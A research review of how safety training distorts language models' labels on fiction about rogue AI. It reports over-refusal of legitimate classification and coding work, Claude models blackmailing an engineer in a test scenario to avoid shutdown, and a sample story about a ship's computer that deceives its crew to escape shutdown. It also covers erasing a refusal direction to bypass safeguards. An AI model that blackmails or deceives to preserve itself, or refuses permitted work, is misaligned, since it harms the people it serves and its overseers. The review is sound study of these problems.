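# How safety training distorts language models' labels on dark fiction about AI

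## Why language models are asked to label stories about rogue AI

Large language models learn from enormous collections of text, most of it taken from the web. Some of that text is rogue-AI fiction, meaning stories in which an AI deceives people, harms them or escapes their control. Researchers want to know how much of this fiction the collections contain and what the AIs in it do. Nobody can read trillions of words, so researchers use another language model as a labeller. The labeller receives a short piece of text and a list of categories, and it returns the categories that apply.

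Nearly every model capable of the job has gone through safety training, which teaches it to decline or soften harmful content. Classifying a story in which a computer kills someone does no harm, but the story resembles the material the model learned to avoid. The model may decline to label the story, or give it a milder or harsher label than it warrants. If these errors occur mostly with the darkest stories, a larger sample will not remove the resulting bias.

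### The hypothesis behind the counting

Interest in these stories comes from a hypothesis called self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned AI acts against the intentions of the people it is supposed to serve. A model that learns to predict text also learns what to expect from different kinds of characters, including AIs. When told that it is an AI assistant, it may behave like the AIs in its training text. If many of those AIs lied when someone tried to switch them off, the model might lie too. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who studies the idea, told the news site Transformer, in *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that it was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

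In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test. They trained four versions of a language model from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments). Each version had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is small by current standards. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text with most of the material about AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AIs facing high-stakes choices. The AIs acted badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

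The team then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. The misaligned option was tempting in a way relevant to the hypothesis, such as letting the AI avoid shutdown or gain resources. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the questions drawn from articles, but not those in the questions drawn from a textbook. At this point all four models were base models, trained only to predict text, with no instruction or safety training.

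| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI material filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment documents added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples affected the models far more than the bad ones did, and the bad ones made no difference on the textbook questions. Filtering helped, but the filter removed research papers and company news as well as fiction about villains, so the drop from 45% to 31% cannot be attributed to the absence of fiction. The synthetic documents were also a mixture of news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots. The test used only two-option questions and small models, with one training run for each condition.

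More direct evidence about fiction comes from Anthropic, whose Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a made-up scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the model had most likely learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. Training it on newly written stories about AIs that behave well reduced misaligned behaviour. A larger set, which combined such stories with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act), cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Stories can therefore change a model's behaviour, but nobody removed the older ones from the training data to test whether they had caused the blackmail.

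The AI Futures Project makes a serious case against the hypothesis in *Against misalignment as self fulfilling*. It argues that pretraining, the long first phase of predicting text, has only a minor influence on a finished model's values. Claude behaves much more like the assistant its makers trained it to be than like the Terminator. In an Anthropic experiment that the group discusses, documents describing Claude as a habitual cheat made it cheat more, but fairly simple later training removed most of the effect.

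Tice and colleagues found mixed evidence that stories about AI shape how models behave. They tested models after further training that included safety examples, using a prompt that described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. A large gap remained: the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. But the model trained on extra documents about misalignment chose that option less often than the ordinary model, which is hard to reconcile with the view that bad stories simply produce bad models.

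To settle this, researchers would have to vary rogue-AI fiction while holding other writing about AI fixed, so they would need to know which documents are rogue-AI fiction. The proposed remedies require the same knowledge. A developer could filter the stories out or use conditional pretraining, which marks stories as "good" or "bad" so that the model learns to tell them apart. According to Transformer, filtering works only if it catches roughly 90% of the problem examples.

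### What a list of words cannot tell apart

Tice and colleagues found their AI material by having a program search every document for terms on a blocklist. Some terms were enough on their own for a document to be removed: the names of fictional machines such as HAL 9000 and Skynet, the names of AI companies and safety organisations, and technical vocabulary such as "LLM" or "transformer". The program also removed any document that contained both a word for an intelligent entity ("AI", "robot") and, anywhere in the text, a word from lists of negative terms ("kills", "deceives", "dangerous"). The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data.

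The team tuned the list on 529 hand-labelled documents, of which 230 concerned misaligned AI or, more broadly, intelligent non-human beings in conflict with people. They aimed to catch all 230 while discarding less than a tenth of the corpus. This trade was sensible for their experiment, because a missed document would contaminate the filtered model, whereas losing an article about robotics would do little damage. They did not recommend the method for production use, and suggested language-model classifiers as a more precise replacement.

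The 9.30% figure, though, is close to useless as an estimate of how much rogue-AI fiction there is. One flagged page is a news report on a public meeting about military AI ethics, which mentions a robot that finds land mines. Another is a podcast transcript, largely an advertisement for a networking course, in which a guest remarks that humans would be in "genocidal conflict" with any equally intelligent species. The list matches words regardless of who does what to whom, so it cannot separate a novel from a policy paper, or a robot that kills from one that finds land mines.

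A blocklist also misses a distinction that may matter more, between an AI that commits a misaligned act and one that considers it but decides against it. The synthetic documents about good behaviour often describe the second. Both kinds of document would use much the same words, so a blocklist would presumably flag both. Yet on the article questions, the documents about good behaviour lowered the misalignment rate to 9%, while those about misaligned behaviour raised it to 51%.

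Language models are used to label stories because they can follow the plot, but they still need instructions on what to look for. In a separate offline analysis, the team tried GPT-5.1 as a filter, and it also removed the meeting report and the podcast page.

### From a document to a corpus total

Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline for labelling narrative in general, described in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*. They measured features such as emotion, conflict and sense of place, not the conduct of AIs, but a pipeline for rogue-AI fiction would have much the same stages.

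The team took its documents from Dolma, an open corpus of more than three trillion tokens. Because web pages vary wildly in length and are full of menus and boilerplate, the team worked with about 51 million three-sentence excerpts from some 15 million documents. In a story, an excerpt this short may include a lie but leave out the death that follows from it. Books bring a further problem, since the machine may be called "the ship" on one page and "Mother" on the next. *LLM_annotate* (Rosenbusch, 2026), a software package for labelling characters in fiction, handles this by splitting the book into chunks and then matching the names that belong to the same character.

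The next step is to write a definition of each category and list the allowed answers, which the labeller receives with the excerpt. Johnson and colleagues wrote five-point rating scales for most of their categories and tested them on people first. One author rated 400 passages, and two other people rated part of the same set. Their agreement averaged 0.75 for characters' inner life and conduct and 0.69 for setting, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Labels that trained human readers agree on are called gold labels, and the machine's labels are judged against them. The team compared three models with the human ratings on 200 of the passages. Agreement averaged 0.71 and no model was best at everything, so they chose Gemma, largely because it was cheap, and used it to label 25,000 passages.

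A labeller replies in text, and a small program called a parser searches the reply for a permitted answer and writes it into a table. Safety training can visibly disrupt labelling at this step. The model may refuse the task and give no label. Separate software that screens inputs or outputs may stop any reply from coming back, which is called a filter block. Or the model may give a label but add a disclaimer, a warning or moral comment that the parser was not designed to handle. Any of these can leave an empty cell in the table, and someone then has to decide how to interpret it.

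The last stage adds up the cells to estimate prevalence, the share of the corpus that truly belongs to a category. This estimate has to account for how the passages were sampled. Johnson and colleagues deliberately over-represented narrative passages, and they warn that their absolute figures do not apply to Dolma as a whole. They also used small classifiers trained on Gemma's labels, rather than Gemma itself, to label the final 13 million passages at a fraction of the cost.

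### A passage and its gold labels

The following passage, invented for illustration, is typical of what a labeller might meet.

> Nothing was wrong with the coolant loop. Petrel, the ship's computer, had checked it twice. But Captain Aalto meant to shut Petrel down at the next port and install a newer system, and a crew chasing a leak would miss the docking window. "Pressure is falling in section four," Petrel told them. "Somebody ought to look." Brandt went. The gauge by the hatch showed the false reading Petrel had put there. Inside, her air line caught on a bracket and tore, and nobody was close enough to reach her. "A dreadful accident," Petrel said at supper, after the docking window had closed.

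If the written definitions are those in the table, the gold labels are as follows. They are stipulated because the text is invented and no panel of readers has rated it.

| Category | Definition | Gold label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | The AI knowingly leads a person to believe something false | Present | Petrel invents the leak and falsifies the gauge |
| Self-preservation | The AI acts to avoid shutdown, replacement or alteration | Present | The lie is meant to make the ship miss the port |
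| Power-seeking | The AI tries to gain control, access or resources it did not have | Absent | Petrel keeps its position and gains nothing new |
| Harm | The AI's act leads to a person's injury or death, intended or not | Present | Brandt dies on an errand that Petrel made up |

Two of these are easy, but a labeller could get the other two wrong. As far as the text shows, Petrel did not plan Brandt's death, so a lenient labeller could call it an accident and mark harm as absent. That would be a softened label, one milder or more neutral than the gold label. The opposite mistake is possible with power-seeking. A scheming ship's computer seems like a machine that would want power, so a labeller could mark power-seeking as present because of the genre. That would be an over-applied label, a harmful category given to a text that does not warrant it.

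Two rates measure how often the labeller makes these mistakes across a corpus. The false benign rate is the share of harmful items that it marks as benign, and the false alarm rate is the share of benign items that it marks as harmful.

### Depicting, endorsing and refusing

Safety training is part of post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Tice and colleagues used a fairly typical recipe, borrowed from the open model OLMo 3. The model first learns to imitate good answers in about two million conversations, more than 100,000 of which are safety examples. It then learns from pairs of answers in which one is preferred to the other, and about 26,000 of these pairs concern safety. The safety material deals largely with misuse, such as requests for dangerous capabilities or toxic text. A model trained this way should decline a real request for help with a crime.

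Petrel's story depicts a lie and a death without recommending either, and a labeller that answers "deception: present" is reporting what a character did, not endorsing it. People easily tell reporting from endorsing, but a model may treat a request to label harmful behaviour as a request for that behaviour. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and it can happen because the request shares words and subject matter with harmful ones. The same confusion could also produce a wrong label instead of a refusal. For instance, the labeller might mark the contents of a cautionary tale as benign because the tale itself is valuable.

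As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a count of how often models refuse to label rogue-AI stories or soften their labels, although the searches for one were not exhaustive.

The closest work is *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025). It had Google's Gemini recall the key decisions made by AIs and robots in 824 works, mostly science fiction, and tag the reasons for the bad ones. Across 13,058 moments, misread instructions accounted for 14.8% and self-preservation for 5.1%. But Gemini worked from memory, without the texts, and was sometimes wrong. It recalled that Skynet launches its missiles in *The Terminator* to save the planet, but in the film Skynet acts because it sees humans as a threat to itself. An error like that would leave the work without a self-preservation label. One case is not enough to blame safety training, and Sermanet and colleagues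 treat the error as ordinary hallucination.

In one encouraging example from their study, the model was given a long list of ethical rules and a scenario modelled on HAL 9000, in which a ship's computer has killed one astronaut and is about to lock out another. The model judged all four possible next moves as three human voters had. So a safety-trained model can reason about a murderous computer without refusing. But its task was to judge what the computer should do next, which suits such a model better than simply recording what the computer did.

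*Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026) uses literary narrative to study the ethics of AI systems and does not ask them to label documents. It examines how the systems refuse or deflect, and it distinguishes reflexive avoidance of a topic from a mere show of concern. Measured rates of refusal and mislabelling come from interviews about violence, criminal rulings, questions about literature, and hateful or partisan posts, so applying any of them to a story like Petrel's is an extrapolation.

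## Why a model balks at a text it is only asked to classify

A model receives the Petrel passage and the labelling instructions as one sequence of tokens. Quotation marks or headings may separate the story from the request, but they are tokens too, and the model has to work out which words express what the user wants. The examples used in safety training can make it worse at this.

### Learning refusal from examples

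In the simplest kind of safety training, a developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal, and trains the model until it produces the refusals itself. The developer usually mixes in harmless requests with helpful answers, so that the model does not start refusing everything. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training minimises as a weighted sum:

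α × (error on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (error on harmless requests)

Here α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value puts more weight on refusing. The formula doesn't mark which words made a request harmful. Xue and colleagues give the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as customers. The deceit is the harmful part, but "Can you help me" and "create a video" also come before the refusal, and the model can learn to associate them with refusing. Xue's team calls these harmless cues refusal triggers.

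To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harm from each training request without changing the rest. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about legally retrieving documents from it. They then safety-trained a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused requests. Before this training, it refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all the cleaned-up ones. With α at 0.2, which put most of the weight on harmless requests, it still refused 71%. When the researchers reworded the cleaned-up requests to resemble the originals less, that 71% fell to 45%.

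How often the model refused depended heavily on which harmless examples it was trained with. It refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems after training with about 22,000 ordinary examples, but only 1% after training with 248 examples built from the cleaned-up requests. This training method is far cruder than a commercial lab's, so the percentages don't show how often current products refuse. Still, they suggest that a model learns to tell harmless requests from harmful ones only if its training includes harmless requests that look harmful.

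Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, looked for the same confusion inside several models. They used prompts from *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues), a collection of 80,000 harmless requests that look harmful. In the models' internal activity, these prompts often lay near the border between clearly harmful and clearly harmless ones. A labelling prompt that quotes a scene in which a machine kills its crew may well fall in the same region.

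### The first words of the reply

Refusals nearly always come at the start of a reply. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) counted 480 refusals by Llama 3 8B on prompts designed to get around its safety training, and 478 began within the first five tokens. The paper attributes this to the training examples, where safe replies open with phrases such as "Sorry" and "I cannot". *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) sampled a published safety-training set and found that most refusals in it decline first and then give a reason.

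The model commits to a response before it writes anything about the passage. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal assessment of harm shows most clearly at the special markers that open the assistant's turn, just before the reply. By then the model has processed the instruction and the story together, but it has not yet written out what the task is.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that ordinary safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, so a model that has begun to answer also tends to carry on. Newer training may weaken this pattern. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. A labeller trained this way might begin to answer and then break off while quoting its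 evidence, though nobody has tested that on stories.

### A direction for refusal

As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. In 2024 researchers found a surprisingly simple trace of refusal there. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

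r = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

They calculated this difference at many points in the model and kept the one with the strongest effect on refusal. Adding r to the activations made a model refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Erasing r made models comply with harmful instructions. These results held in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Developers have since used this erasure to build models that rarely refuse.

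If refusal depends on one direction, anything in the prompt that pushes the activations in that direction, including a quoted story, could trigger a refusal. However, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later compared 11 sets of refusals and found a different direction for each, although pushing along any of them had much the same effect on behaviour. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. That separation is encouraging for labelling, because a labeller has to recognise harm in a text and still report it.

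In the most relevant follow-up, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) embedded sensitive text in routine jobs such as translation and sentiment analysis. A simple classifier could tell from Llama 3.1 8B's activations which job the model had to do, with 99% accuracy by the sixth layer, though this was easier because each job had its own fixed wording. Mistaken refusals also stayed close to other prompts for the same job and did not cluster with refusals of harmful requests. The model seems able to identify the job as sentiment analysis and still refuse. The evidence that mistaken refusals have their own directions in the activations was weaker in the two other models tested.

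### Harmful tasks and harmful content

A request can be harmful because of what the user wants done or because of the material the user supplies. A model makes a task-level refusal when it declines to write bomb instructions, and a content-level refusal when it declines to translate a document because the document contains them. Any refusal to label Petrel's story would be content-level.

Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, ran the largest test of content-level refusal. They had an uncensored model write harmful passages and kept the 1,357 that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, across ten categories, including hate, self-harm and graphic violence. They paired each passage with nine harmless tasks, such as translating, polishing, summarising and writing a story, and gave every pair to nine models.

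Averaged over the models, translation produced harmful output for 51.2% of passages and summarising for 40.0%, but writing new posts on the same topic did so for only 7.1%. Across all tasks, Llama 3 produced harmful output least often, in 4.3% of cases, compared with 35.5% for GPT-5.2 and 44.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Subtracting these figures from 100% does not give refusal rates. A reply counted as harmful if the moderation tool flagged it, so the remaining 48.8% of translations include refusals, milder versions and harmful text that the tool missed. The tool agreed with human annotators about 80% of the time.

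Chu and colleagues suggest that a gap in training data may cause the high figures. They read 500 examples from a large public dataset of human preferences and found none that resembled translating a harmful text. A model that has never seen a harmless task combined with dark material can judge such a prompt only by its resemblance to others, so it may wrongly comply or wrongly refuse.

### A translator's duty and a labeller's

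Chu and colleagues think that models should refuse more often. In their view, a conscientious professional judges the material as well as the job. They note that an international translators' association's code of ethics requires members to refuse texts that could harm the public interest. They also cite a Massachusetts man convicted of supporting al-Qaeda, partly for translating its books and videos. Translation brings harmful knowledge to people who could not read it before, as when a text on ways to bully someone is translated from English into French. They conclude that a model should refuse to translate such a text because doing so helps to spread it.

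None of the nine tasks was classification, and the argument does not apply well to it. A translation does harm by reaching new readers. A label such as "Deception: present" gives a reader no new means of deceiving anyone, and the person who asked for it already has the story. If the model declines, the story stays in the corpus and the researcher has no label for it.

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), researchers used Claude Opus 5 to label AI replies to harmful requests, rather than fiction. They told the model in the prompt that declining to label would prevent no harm, because the text already existed. Claude Opus 5 still declined to label some replies, so the researchers passed those to Claude Opus 4.8 and labelled the last few by hand.

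Fiction is another problem for the translator argument. The moderation tool's violence category covers any content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", with no exception for stories. Brandt's death in the air line would therefore qualify, and a model that followed the argument strictly would have to stop working on a large share of the world's novels. Chu and colleagues accept that models taught to stop could also refuse texts that merely explain something offensive, and they ask developers to balance the two risks.

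The argument is somewhat stronger when a labeller has to return more than a category. Many labelling prompts also ask for a supporting quotation, a summary or a reason, any of which can repeat what the passage contains. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which tests models that read images, argues that extracting and describing harmful text from a picture already spreads it. Maskey and colleagues likewise treat refusals as defensible when the task produces new text that could restate harmful material. This matters little for Petrel, whose lie about section four teaches nobody anything. But if a thriller included a working method for growing a pathogen, a labeller could reasonably give the category and withhold the quotation.

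### Do models refuse to classify?

Models sometimes refuse to classify a text even when the answer is a single word. Maskey and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to label texts as "positive", "negative" or "neutral", and it wrongly refused 27.7% of the time. A typical item asked for the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?" When asked to tag each word's part of speech, the model wrongly refused only 1.6% of the time. The comparison is rough, as the first figure is based on 47 prompts and the second on 186. Still, judging sentiment requires attention to a sentence's meaning in a way that tagging parts of speech does not, and labelling a story for deception or harm is closer to judging sentiment.

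Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, found nearly the opposite with the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used 3,668 exam questions on dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking. The model refused many of them when it answered freely. When it had to choose A, B, C or D, it almost never refused, even on questions that it usually refused when answering freely.

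They then traced what happened inside the model. With an open question, the probability of a refusal rose gradually from about layer 11. With a lettered question, the model selected a letter between layers 15 and 18, and the refusal never formed. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03 for similarity to the refusal direction. Open questions that the model usually refused scored 0.11 to 0.12, but the same questions with lettered answers scored under 0.04. Disabling ten of the components that promote answer letters raised the probability of a refusal's opening word only from under 1% to about 5%, but disabling other components at random had almost no effect. A second model, Qwen3 8B, showed the same pattern more weakly.

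Several differences could explain why one experiment found refusals and the other did not. Epifantsev and colleagues asked for letters and looked only at the model's most likely next token, while Maskey and colleagues asked for words and had another model judge the whole reply. An exam question about a toxin may also look less like a request for harm than a sentence about killing someone does. Nobody has tested these factors separately, so a short list of permitted answers cannot guarantee that the model will give a label.

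In a follow-up, Chu and colleagues had six models check whether each of 94 hateful passages broke the rules before translating it. Harmful translations fell below 5% for five of the models, and from 100% to 27.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models acted in line with their verdicts more than 93% of the time. Asking about harm therefore made them more likely to stop, which could be a problem for prompts that ask whether a story contains killing or deception. But the models did give a verdict before withholding the translation, and a labelling task needs only the verdict.

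### Refusals rise with toxicity

Hate-speech detoxification means rewriting an abusive post politely while keeping its meaning. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, tested nine models on this task with three collections of English posts. Unlike Chu and colleagues, they count any refusal of a harmless instruction as a false refusal, however abusive the post. Refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 32%, depending on the model and the collection. These figures include replies that completed the task but added moral advice.

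The posts that the models refused to rewrite generally scored higher for toxicity on an automatic measure than the average post in their collection, with a few exceptions, such as Mistral on one collection. Swear words seemed to matter less. Only about 20% of the refused posts in one collection contained any, and 50% to 60% in the other two, but these shares are hard to interpret without the figures for posts that the models did rewrite. Posts about nationality were 1.63 times as common among the refusals as in the collections overall, and posts about religion were 1.49 times as common.

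Detoxification is harder than labelling because the model has to rewrite the post while keeping its meaning. But if refusals to label follow the same pattern, most of the missing labels will be for the darkest stories.

### Likely triggers in rogue-AI fiction

Researchers have tested some elements of these stories in other kinds of text. Violent words can cause refusals even when the violence is imaginary. In *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026), Qwen3 declined to explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) found that models differed widely in how they handled harmless role-play, such as a question to a mage about assassination by dream magic. Qwen2-VL, which handles images as well as text, refused 48.6% of these prompts outright, Llama 3.3 refused 8.6%, and DeepSeek-R1 refused none.

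| Feature of the story | Nearest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Violent words such as "kill" | Some models refuse harmless questions that contain them | Measured on other text |
| Graphic death | In the tests by Chu and colleagues, graphic violence led to harmful output more often than any other category | Measured on other text, and points towards fewer refusals |
| Hacking or pathogen plots | Epifantsev and colleagues found many refusals of open exam questions and almost none with lettered answers | Measured on other text |
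| Hostility towards a nation or religion | Im and colleagues found these topics over-represented among refused posts | Measured on other text |
| Manipulation or blackmail | No direct test | Inference |
| An AI speaking in the first person | Role-play prompts from Yuan and colleagues are the closest | Inference |

The row on graphic death is unexpected. It may mean that models tolerate description better than instructions or abuse, which would help with labelling fiction. Or it may only mean that the moderation tool easily detects gore in a model's output.

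Manipulation is on the list because safety training covers requests to deceive or threaten people, and a scheming AI's dialogue can read like the output of such a request. The guess about first-person passages is that the model might take them as an invitation to speak as a rogue AI, because a line such as "I could not let them switch me off" uses the word that the model uses for itself. The role-play prompts support this guess only loosely, because they asked the model to adopt a character and a labelling prompt does not.

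The length of the excerpt may also matter. When Chu and colleagues mixed harmful passages with harmless ones, four of the six models became much more willing to translate them. For GPT-4 Turbo, the rate of harmful output was 32 percentage points higher when a tenth of the text was harmful than when all of it was. By analogy, a model may be more likely to refuse a three-sentence excerpt that contains only the killing than the full chapter.

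## Refusals and blocked replies: how often labels go missing

Refusals, filter blocks and replies that are blank for other reasons all leave an empty cell in the results table. To tell them apart, a researcher has to check the log, where the labelling software stores each raw reply.

### What a missing label looks like in the log

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, October 2026) contains examples of all three. Foster and colleagues gave 17 models 236 expert-written questions about language, logic and literature. In a second run they used up to ten rewordings of each question, for a total of 2,131 prompts per model.

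Written refusals are the easiest to recognise, because the log shows the model declining in plain text. One question asked for lewd anime recommendations based on a misread metaphor in a folk song. A good answer would have explained the metaphor, but Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B refused without analysing it. Llama 3.1 also refused a question about the grammar of the phrase "in sexless marriages".

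Filter blocks affected only one model in the study, as far as the logs show. Claude Fable 5, a commercial model from Anthropic, failed to answer 47 of the 2,131 reworded prompts (2.2%), and the logs record content filtering for all 47. The filter blocked every version of three questions. One quoted a passage by Kant into which the question's author had inserted the word "genome" to see whether models would notice the anachronism. Another asked for a linguistic analysis of the nonsense sentence "precutatording aferts can be retrous".

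The word "genome" may have set off a filter for dangerous biology, but Foster and colleagues do not say which filter was responsible, and the nonsense sentence contains no obvious trigger. Three questions with at most ten versions each can account for no more than 30 of the blocks, so at least 17 were on other questions, where the filter blocked some wordings and let others through.

Blank replies are harder to interpret. In the first run, 41 of 4,012 replies were blank, and the records rarely include a reason. Six came from Fable 5, after three attempts at each question. Three of those six were replies to the questions that the filter later blocked in every version, so filtering is a likely cause, although Foster and colleagues could not confirm it. But 22 of the blanks came from Ministral 3 14B Base, a base model with no safety training.

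The second run is an even stronger reason not to count blanks as refusals. Of its 860 failed replies, 757 came from the reasoning version of Ministral 3, which returned token identifiers with no readable answer. This looks like a technical fault, but counting every blank as a refusal would have attributed it to safety training.

| Kind of missing label | What the log contains | How it can mislead |
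|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Text in which the model declines the task | The text may mention a category, which a parser could record as a label |
| Filter block | No text, or text that breaks off, with a status code | It looks like a blank if the software saves only the text |
| Blank reply | No text, and no status code that explains it | The cause may have nothing to do with safety |

A filter block is easy to overlook because, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, it arrives with the status code of a normal response, not an error. The field that records why the reply ended contains the word "refusal", but a refusal written by the model itself can produce the same entry. A second field distinguishes the two by naming the filter that blocked the reply, as Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains. A project that saves neither field cannot recover this information later.

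Filters can also cut off a reply that has already begun, as Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes. A labeller working through several categories might then return a label for deception but none for harm. In an older version of that page, Anthropic told developers to remove or change the blocked request before continuing, because the model would otherwise keep refusing. If that still applies, a labeller that reads a novel chapter by chapter in a single conversation could lose the labels for every chapter after the first block.

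### Recognising a written refusal

Researchers often count refusals by searching replies for typical phrases, but these phrases go out of date. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified the refusals of 16 models to 200 truly harmful requests, and also compared older and newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In that comparison, models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 0% to 4%. A search for "I'm sorry" would therefore miss almost all of the newer refusals.

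Other features of refusals make them hard to find. Across the 16 models, 23% of refusals gave no reason. In 10%, the model only implied that it would not do the task. In 39%, the model supplied something else instead, such as safety information, so the reply could look like a completed task.

Phrase lists can also flag replies that aren't refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), which concerns requests from people defending computer systems, found that such a list agreed with human readers on only 80% of 200 replies and counted too many refusals. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports a better result from a study of bias, in which 63 of 67 flagged replies were real refusals. The other four contained a refusal phrase but gave long, substantive answers to prompts about North Korea. Every flagged reply that opened with a refusal phrase was a real refusal.

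Searching replies for refusal phrases can produce false matches on rogue-AI fiction, because fictional machines also refuse things. HAL 9000's best-known line is "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." If a labeller correctly quoted that line as evidence, its reply would be counted as a refusal unless the search covered only the start of the reply.

A poorly written parser may also record a label that the model never gave. If a model writes that it cannot label a passage because the passage depicts deception, the parser may record "deception" as the label. A refusal phrase also doesn't prove that the label is missing. Chu and colleagues saw replies in which a model said it could not help and then supplied harmful content anyway.

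A second language model can sort the replies more reliably. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes using one to find refusals to edit offensive posts, after phrase lists had performed worse. In the study by Li and colleagues, the judging model was compared with human readers on 100 replies, and they agreed on 95 about whether a model had done what the user asked. But the judging model has had safety training too, and it refused to classify 0.5% of the replies.

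### Interviews with survivors of gun violence

The heaviest losses come from a study of real speech, *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues, 2026). The study tested whether small open models could mark the themes in interview transcripts, which social scientists call coding. The interviews were with 21 Black men from the Washington, DC area who had survived gun violence, and they averaged about 11,500 words. The team split most of them into passages of no more than 256 tokens, about a paragraph each, and asked Llama 3.2 1B or Llama 3.1 8B to list the themes. They did this 118 times, varying the model, the prompt and the way they divided the text.

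On average, the models refused 44% of the requests, but the rate varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. For some of the men, refusals removed up to 65% of their account.

Most of the prompts told the model that it was an anthropologist analysing interviews to understand the experiences of gun violence survivors. The models still objected, most often to the violence, which they tended to call too graphic. In some replies they declined to "discuss content that promotes or glorifies violence", although the men were describing how someone had hurt them. They almost always refused passages containing a racial slur that the men used without hostility. They also often refused passages about race or sexual activity, which were central topics of the original research.

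The main results showed little sign of these losses. Three human coders had settled on 11 themes, and the best run with each model found all 11. A run's refusal rate had almost no correlation with how many of the human themes it found, probably because a theme that comes up in dozens of passages can still be found even if the model skips half of them. Such results may be good enough for a researcher who wants a list of themes, but not for one who wants to know how many passages describe a killing.

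The 44% figure probably overstates what would happen with rogue-AI fiction. The interviews contained slurs and frank talk about sex, which are less common in that fiction. The task was also more open-ended than labelling, because the models had to describe the themes in their own words and some prompts asked for quotations. Zhu and colleagues do not report separate refusal rates for the two models, so the very small 1B model may have produced a disproportionate number of the refusals.

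### Criminal rulings in Switzerland

Larger and newer models refused much less often, even when the material was at least as grim. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court uses language models to draft translations and summaries, and its criminal rulings regularly trigger refusals and warnings. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein et al., 2026) measured the problem using more than 15,000 public rulings. From these, the researchers selected 648 long passages containing obscene, sexual or violent words. Three language models ranked the passages by severity, comparing them in pairs, and the researchers kept the top 100. Of these, 89% concerned sexual content or minors and 11% physical violence.

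The team prepared each passage in German, French, Italian and English, then asked for translations and summaries with instructions in different languages. This produced 5,200 prompts, and five open models each answered every prompt three times. Three other models judged the replies by majority vote. The judges agreed almost perfectly on what counted as a refusal and fairly well on what counted as a disclaimer.

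| Model | Refusals, summaries | Refusals, translations | Disclaimers, summaries | Disclaimers, translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |

Every model received the same prompts, so differences in the material cannot explain these gaps. A project using GPT-OSS would lose about one summary in seven, while one using Qwen3 would lose none. Gemma 4 almost never refused, but it added a disclaimer to more than a quarter of its translations. In a labelling task, a disclaimer would be a smaller problem than a refusal, because a parser that can handle the extra text could still extract the label.

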